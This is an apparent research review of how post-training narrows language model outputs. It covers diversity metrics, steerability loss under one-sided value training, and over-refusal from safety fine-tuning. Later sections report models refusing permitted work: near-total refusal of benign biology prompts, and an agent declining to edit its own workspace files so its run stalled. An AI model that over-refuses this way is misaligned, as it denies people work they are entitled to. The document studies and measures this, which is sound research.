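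In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time will lose to an opponent who always plays paper. The opponent wins half the rounds and loses only a quarter. All of the player's moves are legal, so in tasks like this, a grader who checks outputs one at a time will miss the harm caused by the loss of breadth.

### Models that vary too much

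*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with a human target instead of with base models. It uses the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers are the same:

$$C(p)=\sum_y p(y)^2,\qquad R=\frac{C(q)}{C(p)},$$

where p describes people's answers and q the model's. If R is 2, the model has half as many effective choices as people do. If R is below 1, the model varies too much, which the paper calls over-dispersion.

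The paper tested four small post-trained models from the Gemma and Qwen families by having each answer three large opinion surveys as a member of a given demographic group. Three models gave answers that were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level, at 0.99 to 1.10.

On programming problems, identical answers are too rare to be a useful measure, so the paper measured how similar two programs were in structure. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and both Qwen models' programs were more varied than those written by humans. But the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the extra variety may have come from programs that didn't solve the problem.

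Supervised fine-tuning on human answers corrected both errors. With the full survey data, every model's median ratio was between 0.99 and 1.02, and on the programming problems the ratios moved towards 1 from both sides. The full distributions of survey answers also became much closer to the human ones. The paper compared these because a model could get the answers wrong, for example by swapping the shares of two opinions, and still have R = 1.

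Small datasets could worsen the narrowing. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before it recovered. After about 3,000 examples, all the survey ratios stayed within 10% of 1. Random error alone can cause this kind of narrowing. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and fine-tuning on a small sample gives the model a 70–30 split, with either answer equally likely to be favored. The model is right on average over many training runs, but in each run C is 0.58 instead of 0.50, so R is 1.16. Errors in the average can push R in either direction, so fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model.

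With enough data, the model's diversity has to approach the target's, because

$$|C(q)-C(p)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

If the divergence for a survey question is 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. The bound is much less useful for long answers, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.002 per token over 500 tokens gives a total of 1, and the bound no longer limits the difference.

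These results depend on a sample of the answers people actually give, and safety data in which every refusal has the same wording don't provide one.

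## Whether the lost outputs were wrong, and whether they can be recovered

Wrong answers add to a base model's variety, so researchers must check which answers are correct before measuring a loss of breadth. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developer has released a copy from every stage of post-training.

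### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared the base model with 12 post-trained versions, which belong to three lines:

- **Think** models reason at length before they answer. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their supervised fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used examples from more sources, including several GPT models.
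- **RL-Zero** models skipped the first two stages. Developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or general tasks.

Each version answered every prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks including programming, summarising, writing stories and discussing contested topics. The table shows how the mean embedding distance between answers changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

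| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Instruct ended 38 points below the base model, but its fine-tuning started from a Think model that had already lost 62 points. On the median task, the Instruct data restored about 40% of what the Think data had removed. Broader examples could therefore reverse at least some of the early narrowing.

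Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine where diversity collapses. The comparison fits this, but the two lines also differ in their starting points and in whether they reason before answering. No experiment changed the data alone. Both lines ended with about the same level of diversity, so broader data may only have delayed its loss.

Post-trained models often used more varied words to express more similar content. In story writing, the Think line's embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A language model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons, so by its judgment the stories improved as they became more alike. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, embedding distance fell by 78%.

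### Marking the answers first

On six tasks a program can check the answers. For these, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance among all 16 answers, Dₐ, and the distance among the correct ones, D꜀, wherever at least two were correct. If post-training had only removed errors, Dₐ would fall and D꜀ would stay the same. A natural estimate of the share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers is therefore

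$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{post}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{post}}}.$$

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Dₐ fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, and D꜀ fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The drop in D꜀ (0.085) is 70% of the drop in Dₐ (0.121). Karouzos and colleagues report slightly different shares from those calculated this way, so the table gives both.

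| Task | Share reported | Share calculated from the average distances |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | under 10% | about 10% |

The gap matters most for MBPP, where narrowing is the smaller part of the loss by the reported share but the larger part by the calculated share. Correct MBPP programs also became much more alike in structure, with a measure of structural difference falling from 0.93 to 0.59 in the Think line.

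The low figure for HumanEval is hard to interpret. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the base model solved only 14% of them at least once, while the final Think model solved 96%. The base model's correct answers therefore come from a few problems, probably the easiest, while the Think model's come from nearly all of them. Comparing the two averages doesn't show how the range of correct answers to any one problem changed.

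The high figure for IFEval has a different weakness. Answers on IFEval are scored as correct if they meet constraints such as a word limit, so a dull or false answer can pass. Some of the apparent narrowing among correct answers may therefore be the removal of poor ones. In mathematics, correct solutions all reach the same result, so the narrowing is in the written working.

Variety among correct solutions is useful when a developer samples several solutions and takes the most common final answer. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as varied, and voting over 16 solutions raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. Variety can also help when only one attempt needs to succeed. On HumanEval, the final Instruct model scored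 81% on single attempts, below the Think model's 88%, but with 16 attempts it scored 98% and the Think model 96%.

### Why RL-Zero stays diverse

RL-Zero keeps nearly all of the base model's diversity and most of its errors. On GSM8K, the six RL-Zero versions were right on 50% to 61% of first attempts, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model. All of these models solved about 95% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so they differed mainly in how reliably they found an answer that the base model could already produce. Most of the RL-Zero models had changed little from the base model, and a KL penalty can't explain this because their training didn't use one.

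After longer training on code, one version reached 66.5% first-attempt accuracy on HumanEval, up from the base model's 1.6%. Its answers as a whole were slightly more varied than the base model's (0.44 against 0.41), but its correct answers were less varied (0.07 against 0.12). The second comparison is uncertain because the two models' correct answers again come from different sets of problems. Still, a model can score high on variety across all its answers without producing a wide range of correct ones.

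### Several views in one answer

Counting distinct answers can also miss variety inside each answer. Suppose a base model answers the question about mice five times and suggests traps twice, sealing holes once, storing food once and something irrelevant once. A chatbot might list all three methods every time. Its answers would be nearly identical, but a user would learn more from one of them than from any one of the base model's.

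*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that this explains much of the apparent loss. A model has distributional pluralism if its samples express different views, and Overton pluralism if a single answer presents the range of reasonable views. The paper compares the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests, with five samples per prompt.

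On the controversial questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between two answers was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, whose answers were about eleven times as long. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the base model's answers 2.2 out of 5 and the chat model's 4.8. The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", whereas the chat model much more often presented both sides. For the open-ended requests, Lake and colleagues also had GPT-4 check whether the chat model's answer covered the information in each base answer. Base answers with information that the chat model left out tended to be unhelpful.

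This is good evidence that some of the lost variety was worthless and that some of it moved inside longer answers. But the evidence comes from small models and two English datasets, and usefulness was judged by another language model. Gathering several views in one answer can't replace variety when the user needs a single item, such as a story or a move in a game. Karouzos and colleagues accept both error removal and real narrowing as explanations, in proportions that depend on the task.

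### Counting only good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count how many different good answers a user gets from a fixed number of samples. For K samples, their basic measure is

$$\frac{\text{number of valid answers with different meanings}}{K}.$$

The experiments tested models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. A program counts as valid if it runs on every test input and returns something. Two programs count as having the same meaning if they return the same outputs. For stories, a language model judged quality and similarity.

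On measures that ignore quality, models often looked less diverse after preference training. When Shypula and colleagues counted only valid programs, these models were more diverse than base models and models with supervised fine-tuning alone. Preference training made the valid programs less varied, but it raised their share so much that the total number of different valid programs still went up.

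Preference training can increase the number of distinct valid outputs while making valid outputs repeat one another more. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 work and 18 of those do different things. After preference training, 90 work and 45 of those do different things. The user gets more distinct working programs, but their share of all working programs falls from 90% to 50%. Someone collecting ideas should care about the number of distinct working programs, but its increase doesn't show that training preserved the base model's range of valid answers.

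Because larger samples contain more repeats, Shypula and colleagues also compare answers in pairs. Their formula for programs treats a working program and a broken one as completely different. Five broken programs and five identical working ones would score 0.56, while ten identical working programs would score 0. A model can therefore still get a higher score by making errors. Their formula for stories avoids this problem by multiplying each difference by the quality of both stories.

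### Gone, or only improbable?

If a different prompt or sampling setting brings back valid answers that post-training made rare, the model hasn't lost the ability to produce them. Lake and colleagues tested the reverse, whether a base model could produce the chat model's answers. They gave the base model examples and a summary of the chat model's answer to each question. On the open-ended requests, the closest of the base model's five attempts resembled the chat answer about as much as two chat answers resembled each other. The summaries contained much of the content, but the result fits the idea that post-training mostly changes the probabilities of answers the base model could already give.

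Karouzos and colleagues tried to recover diversity by making the Think models skip their reasoning. They report that this failed on every task, and their figures support this for most tasks, but in summarisation the distance between answers roughly doubled. On one set of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse. On those posts, a judge preferred 13% of them to the reference summaries, down from 38%, so much of the recovered variety may have come from poor summaries.

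Raising the temperature is the most direct way to make rare answers more common. In the four-answer example, after training with β = 10, a temperature of 5 would give the three valid answers probabilities of 41%, 33% and 25%, close to their original proportions. The invalid answer's probability would rise from about one in a billion to only 0.7%. It stays low because the invalid answer has a much lower reward and each answer is a single token, so errors can't build up as they do in long answers. Shypula and colleagues counted fewer good, different programs when the temperature was too low or too high.

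Karouzos and colleagues say that changes at inference, when the model is running, can't solve the problem alone. They cite earlier work by Verine and colleagues, which found that adjusting the temperature could not restore what training had removed. Their own temperature test covered only the base model, whose diversity was 11% lower at the study's settings than at the model's recommended settings. Their choice of settings therefore doesn't explain a 62% loss, but the test doesn't show how much diversity a higher temperature could recover in the post-trained models.

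### Asking for a distribution

A prompt can also ask for variety directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called Verbalized Sampling, which needs no training. The user writes "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities" instead of asking for one joke. The model lists five jokes with a probability for each, and a program then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities.

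The method rests on an explanation of mode collapse called typicality bias: annotators systematically prefer familiar text to novel text, even when both are good. One simple way to model this is to add a bonus of a·log π₀(y) to the reward, so that answers the base model finds likely score higher. The optimum from preference training then becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\,1+a\beta}\,e^{\beta\,\text{quality}(y)}.$$

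With a = 0.1 and β = 10, training squares the base probabilities. If two jokes are equally good and one was four times as likely as the other before training, it becomes sixteen times as likely. Asking for a list of five jokes about coffee may help because a typical list contains five different jokes, not just the single most typical one.

Asking for probabilities may matter less than asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers, on simple questions with many answers. The table shows the share of possible answers covered.

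| Model and prompt | First 10 answers | First 100 answers | First 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, plain request | 48% | 92% | 97% |
| Llama 8B, Verbalized Sampling | 44% | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 48% | 93% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, Verbalized Sampling | 44% | 78% | 92% |

The two prompts differ in more than the request for probabilities. In more closely matched pairs of prompts, adding that request changed coverage at 100 answers by between -6 and +6 points. These questions are also much simpler than the creative tasks that the method seems best suited to.

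A post-trained model can still produce most of the possible answers to questions like these when simply asked to list them. GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers here, although it gave fewer than three distinct answers in ten separate draws on NoveltyBench. The two sets of prompts differ, so the comparison is rough.

### Training on one side of a disagreement

A model can favour one view by default and still argue for another on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, where a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, where the model loses the ability to express a different perspective when told to.

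The questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options. One is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. They cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. Because neither option is wrong, removing errors can't explain any loss of breadth.

Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each dimension, which makes 12 copies. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on the first and RLHF on the second. They kept two whole topics, work and family, out of the training data, along with a third of the remaining questions. At each stage they gave the models three tests:

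- **Default:** which option does the model choose when the prompt mentions no perspective?
- **Steering:** does it choose the matching option when told to follow one side, and also when told to follow the other?
- **Recognition:** can it pick out which option matches a described perspective, for both sides?

The table gives Llama 3.1's results on questions it had not trained on. The last column shows the effect of a later repair.

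| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The first figure is exactly 50% because it averages copies trained in opposite directions. Steerability fell quickly, to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. The loss was just as severe on work and family, so the models had learned to favour a value, not just the answers to particular questions.

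Stronger pressure generally made the loss worse in the multiple-choice tests. With DPO, steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20. With RLHF, Dierking and colleagues also reversed the preferred answer on some training questions. When 25% of the labels favoured the other side, default collapse at β = 1,000 reached 93%, about the same as with no disagreement. When 45% did, it still reached 70%. The formula for the optimum predicts this amplification of majorities, except that the disagreement here was spread across questions.

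### How much the models really lost

The near-total loss of steerability depends on the test format. Dierking and colleagues also removed the multiple-choice options and asked the models to answer in their own words. A judge model rated each answer on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully expresses the requested side. When Llama 3.1 was told to argue against its training, its average score fell from 6.28 before fine-tuning to 5.12 afterwards. It had become less willing or able to take the other side, but on average it still did, even though it almost never picked that side's option in the multiple-choice test.

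The free-text results for RLHF are also less consistent with the idea that pressure causes the loss. Longer training made models harder to steer, but a larger β did not. The final score was 4.31 at β = 10 and 5.38 at β = 1,000. The multiple-choice results after RLHF also call for caution, because many of these models assigned less than 40% of their probability to the letters A and B. In those cases, the test compares two answers that the model would often not have given.

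A model that ignores an instruction may fail to recognize which option the instruction calls for, or it may recognize that option and choose the other one anyway. In most cases where steering failed in the multiple-choice test, the model also failed to recognize the option called for. A smaller group of questions fitted the second explanation, which Dierking and colleagues describe as refusing to defer to the instruction.

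They then trained the collapsed Llama models only to recognise which option matched a described perspective. This brought steerability back to 95% after a small number of steps. The trained side usually remained the default, but one copy, trained towards short-term benefits, chose that side on only 35% of questions afterwards. In free text, the models scored 6.63 in both directions, higher than before any fine-tuning, although 13% of the answers were unusable.

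The quick recovery suggests that the models had kept much of what they needed to express the other side. But recognition training also gave them correct answers for both sides, in prompts worded much like the steering prompts, so it may have retaught part of the skill. In a second experiment, Dierking and colleagues trained models on survey questions where very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans give opposite answers. Steerability fell from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%, which weakens the link between recognition and steerability. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

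### From one-sided training to deployed models

Dierking and colleagues made the training artificially one-sided to identify its effects. Each copy started from the same model, and the two copies for each dimension were trained on the same questions with opposite labels. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that one-sided training can make valid answers harder to obtain, even on new topics and even when the user asks for those answers.

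The experiment can't show how much steerability a deployed chatbot has lost. Developers train chatbots on many kinds of request, including many whose right answer depends on the user's instructions. Such examples might protect steerability the way recognition training restores it. Dierking and colleagues say their setup isn't meant to describe deployed models. They cite work by Sorensen and colleagues in which released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base versions. That result is consistent with the experiment, but those models differ from their base versions in many other ways.

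CDEval also has no questions that test the comparable risk in safety fine-tuning, which is that a model trained to avoid an invalid answer also resists requests for a valid one. For example, a developer who trains a model never to recommend an open saucer of poison wants it to withhold that answer even when a user insists, but the model might also resist requests for a valid answer, such as poison in a box that a child can't open.

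### Setting the proportions of different views

Recognition training makes the other side available on request but mostly leaves the default alone. To change the default, Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose a target distribution q over perspectives, such as half for each side. If p is the distribution of perspectives in the model's answers, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

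The last term penalises departures from the target, and a smaller η makes the penalty stronger. At the optimum, the share of each perspective s is

$$p^*(s)\;\propto\;p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{\,1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\,\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta},$$

where p_RLHF gives the shares that ordinary RLHF would produce. Suppose RLHF would lead to a 99–1 split and the target is 50–50. If η equals β, the result is about 91–9. If η is one ninth of β, it is about 61–39. With η fixed, no perspective in the target disappears as β grows, whereas under ordinary RLHF the share of any perspective with a lower maximum reward shrinks to zero.

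The new term changes only the balance between perspectives. Within each perspective, answers keep the proportions that ordinary RLHF would give them. If RLHF would reduce the case for careful planning to a single stock paragraph, the model will give that paragraph more often, with no more variety in the argument.

The practical version is called stance-distribution matching. One judge model identifies the prompts that involve the chosen dimension, and another scores each sampled answer on the seven-point scale. Estimating the distribution for every prompt would take too many samples, so the method combines the scores from all relevant prompts. A model can therefore meet a 50–50 target without any diversity on a single prompt, by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues defend matching across prompts as the more natural goal, since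 few users ask the same question repeatedly.

Two runs on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters tested the method, each rewarding one side of one dimension while setting a target for another. In the first run, the rewarded side's share rose from 43% to 97%, and the divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the share rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The second run's weaker result may reflect a conflict between the two goals, because many questions involved both dimensions. The same judge supplied the training signal and scored the final answers, so the models may partly have learned what that judge tends to reward. Whether the method preserves steerability remains untested.

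## Refusal as lost coverage

Safety fine-tuning can reduce a model's coverage in two ways. The model may refuse requests that the developer's policy permits, which reduces its coverage across prompts, or it may give nearly the same answer every time, which reduces its diversity within a prompt. Studies of output diversity mostly examine how similar a model's answers are, but safety fine-tuning affects refusals more directly because it often teaches models to refuse.

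Either loss can occur without the other. Suppose we send the same 100 permitted requests to four models and sample ten replies per request from each model. Suppose also that every reply except a refusal is acceptable.

| Model | Requests answered | Different answers to each answered request | Different request–answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 99 | 6 | 594 |
| Over-refusing | 33 | 6 | 198 |
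| Repetitive | 99 | 2 | 198 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | none | 0 |

The over-refusing model and the repetitive model have lost the same number of request–answer pairs, but their users would have different complaints. The over-refusing model leaves two-thirds of requests unanswered, while the repetitive model answers nearly all of them but gives much the same answer when a request is repeated.

If refusals count as acceptable replies, all four models are valid on every request, even the one that refuses everything. They are valid on 99%, 33%, 99% and 0% of requests if refusing a permitted request counts as an error. By this second measure, training that causes over-refusal reduces both breadth and validity rather than trading one for the other.

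Refusals can also distort measurements of diversity. Suppose a model gives five different answers to a question about mice equally often, so two draws differ 80% of the time. If it starts refusing half the time, always in the same words, the figure falls to 70%, although its actual answers are as varied as before. To measure diversity within a prompt, researchers have to exclude refusals first.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

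An over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model declines. Models rarely refuse plainly innocent questions, so researchers write harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest, an early test by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 contrasting prompts that are unsafe. Cui and colleagues automated the process for OR-Bench. According to *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote harmful prompts, reworded them into harmless ones that still sounded toxic, and kept those that a model was likely to refuse. This selection makes OR-Bench good at exposing over-refusal, but its rates are a poor estimate of how often ordinary users meet a refusal.

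Both tests are now too easy for the best models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent six current models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated. A good score on an old test can also come from training on it. The developers of two published models had included XSTest in the training data. When Kim and colleagues retrained the models without those prompts, one answered slightly fewer of the safe prompts and the other answered far fewer.

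Developers now write their own tests and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's test uses harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* gave over-refusal rates of 0.05% for Claude Opus 4 and 0.08% for Opus 4.1, a difference well within the margin of error. The share of harmful requests that received a harmless response rose from 97.27% for Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1, so harmful replies fell by more than half without a detectable rise in over-refusal.

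The 2026 version of the test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives these rates:

| Model | Used directly, with no added instructions | In the claude.ai app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Anthropic revises the test between releases, so the 2025 and 2026 rates aren't strictly comparable. It has since released Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

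Every model in the table refuses more in the app, where Anthropic adds instructions called a system prompt. On questions about suicide and self-harm, the system prompt raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless replies to risky requests from 99.3% to 100%, and its rate of refusing harmless requests from 0% to 0.45%. The share of longer conversations on the subject that Anthropic judged appropriate throughout rose from 60% to 94%. A few paragraphs of instructions can therefore increase validity and slightly reduce coverage without changing the model's weights.

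The tradeoff between refusing malicious requests and carrying out permitted ones varies a good deal between models. For its July 2026 system card on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave models acting as coding agents 61 malicious requests and 61 that were permitted, though sometimes sensitive. Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests and carried out 91.6% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused 89.0% and carried out 99.8%, while Mythos 5 refused 90.3% and carried out 99.6%. If there is a limit on how well a model can do both, these models probably haven't all reached it.

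### Near-zero averages and near-total refusal

Outside tests sometimes give very different results. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research and found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the time even on prompts in the benign tier. That figure is only a rough estimate, because the tier has just 12 prompts, each tried five times. Across all tiers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 81% of the time, while Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the time. Changing the framing of the same requests raised Nova Pro's refusal rate from under 1% to 87%, whereas Opus 4.7 stayed above 94% in every framing.

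A model can refuse almost every request on one subject and still have a near-zero average refusal rate. If biology research made up 1% of harmless requests, and a model refused 92% of those and nothing else, its overall refusal rate would be 0.92%, even though it would be almost useless to a biologist.

Some refusals come from safeguards outside the trained model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that passed some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one tester's index, mostly science questions, and that another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic measured an over-refusal rate of 0.01% for the same model in its own test, which used a different mix of subjects. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*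 (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred areas such as virology and toxicology. A developer can loosen a filter like this without retraining the model, so the model may have been able to give the blocked answers all along.

The policy can also differ between users. OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that it trained the model so that its refusal boundary can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high-risk. The target language K then depends on who is asking, and a refusal that counts as an error for one user may be correct for another.

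Tests that ask a single question also miss refusals in the middle of a job. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing machine-learning research, describes Opus 4.7 occasionally mistaking the files in its own workspace for untrusted third-party code. It then refused to edit them, and the run ended without any progress. (The benchmark now opens with a passage of instructions meant to prevent this.)

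### Safe answers that aren't refusals

Refusing is a valid reply to an unsafe request, but it isn't the only one. A model can also explain the risk, describe the subject in general terms or suggest a safer way to do the same thing. Tests that score only refusals as correct count all of these as failures.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (June 2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on general instructions and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests after each pass through the data. One judge model classified each reply as complying or refusing, and another classified it as harmful or not. Compliance was generally more common than harm, so some replies were safe without being refusals. In the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Harmful replies became rarer over the course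 of training while compliance rose, so judging the model's safety by its refusals would lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by its harmful replies.

After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, some models replied to unsafe requests with a single letter, and the harm judge marked many of these letters as unsafe. One Qwen model's harm rate rose from 27% to 49% after such training, but part of the rise may reflect an inability to write sentences rather than more harmful content. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only ordinary task data, so their results concern how safety is measured and don't show how safety data affect a model.

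The choice between the two measures matters more once developers train on them. A reward for refusing treats every other safe reply as invalid, so a model that follows it will lose valid answers. Defining K too narrowly explains this loss without any theorem.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards answers for being both safe and helpful, starts with supervised examples. To produce them, a model receives the request and the written policy and reasons about how much it can safely say. OpenAI discards unsafe answers and trains the new model on the rest without showing it the policy.

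To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the other post-training data the same, and changed only the kind of safety training. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy then compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
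|---|---|---|
| Replies that reviewers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which reviewers found it more helpful | 30% | 53% |

Automated graders found a similar pattern on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safety improved on dual-use requests, which can serve harmless or harmful ends. It stayed about the same on other requests, except for a small decline on openly malicious ones about illicit behaviour. Among safe replies to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, but the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

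Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2. The training reward also favours refusals with useful alternatives, so the graders were partly looking for what the model had learned to produce. The human comparisons are better evidence, because the reviewers judged helpfulness for themselves. Together, the scores and comparisons suggest that refusal training had removed useful answers that the model could have given safely.

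OpenAI's released models show a larger difference, but they also differ in many other ways. Of o3's unsafe replies to the biology prompts, 42.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A yes-or-no measure of validity would not show this difference, since all of these replies are invalid.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. These replies are not necessarily more varied. A model that answers every risky question with the same apology and the same three suggestions is more helpful than one that only apologises, but hardly more diverse. Yuan and colleagues drew four replies to each of the 9,000 prompts, enough for a rough measure of diversity, but they graded each reply separately.

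### Training on harmful prompts alone

Changing the mix of prompts is another way to find out what safety data do. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) did this in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* with two Llama models (8 billion and 3 billion parameters) that Meta had already safety-trained.

The researchers took 5,000 harmful prompts from a public collection of attacks and sampled 64 replies to each. They kept only the prompts that drew both harmful and harmless replies, which left 2,388 for the larger model. They paired each of these with one of the model's own safe replies to make a training example. Some versions of the model were trained on the hardest half of these prompts and others on a random half. The training data for the mixed versions alternated harmful prompts with harmless ones that resembled attacks, and each harmless prompt was paired with a reply in which the model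 had complied. A control version was trained only on ordinary harmless prompts.

The table shows the results for the larger model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that drew a harmful reply.

| Further training | Attack success rate | Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble attacks | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
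| Ordinary harmless prompts (control) | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest harmful prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random harmful prompts | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest harmful prompts, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random harmful prompts, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on harmful prompts alone made attacks much less successful, but the model then refused about a third of plain harmless requests. In the control, further training by itself did not cause these refusals. Mixing in harmless prompts reversed 57–86% of the extra refusals on prompts that resemble attacks and just over 60% of those on plain prompts. It also raised the attack success rate by 3 to 5 points, though the rate stayed well below its starting level. In the smaller model, refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 5% to 44–55% with harmful prompts alone and fell to 14–19% with mixing.

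In the mixed versions, using the hardest harmful prompts gave better protection against attacks, while selecting harmful prompts at random led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts that resemble attacks. With the random selection, the larger model refused 30.0% of these harmless prompts, about the same as the 30.5% for a control given the same amount of training, so the remaining refusals on that test may have little to do with safety data. But on a second set of similar prompts, the mixed version refused 39.8%, compared with 24.2% for the control.

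These results fit the argument that training moves valid and invalid outputs together when the data don't distinguish them. If every prompt that looks like an attack is a harmful request paired with a safe reply, the data contain no evidence that such a prompt can be harmless. Examples of harmless prompts that look like attacks supply that evidence, much as labels on safe strings do in the theory of safe generation. But the argument doesn't predict refusals of plain harmless prompts, which don't obviously resemble attacks. In those cases, the model seems to have generalised from its new examples far more widely than the data required.

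In every test, Gupta and colleagues had the model choose its most likely token at each step. This produces only one answer per prompt, so the experiment provides no evidence about how similar the model's answers to the same prompt would be.

### Did lighter training preserve diversity?

Kim and colleagues come closer to connecting safety training with diversity. Their method, TARS, trains a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason about safety before it answers. They first train the model on about 3,600 examples of another model reasoning about harmful prompts, then use reinforcement learning on a mix of harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that sound harmful.

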